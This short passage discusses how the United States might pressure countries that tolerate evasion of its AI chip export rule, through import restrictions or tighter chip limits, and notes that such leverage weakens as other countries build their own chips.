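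Without an international agreement, a country can still put pressure on the countries that developers move to. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the United States will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports. These threats depend on American control of the chip supply, so they weaken as other countries learn to make their own chips.
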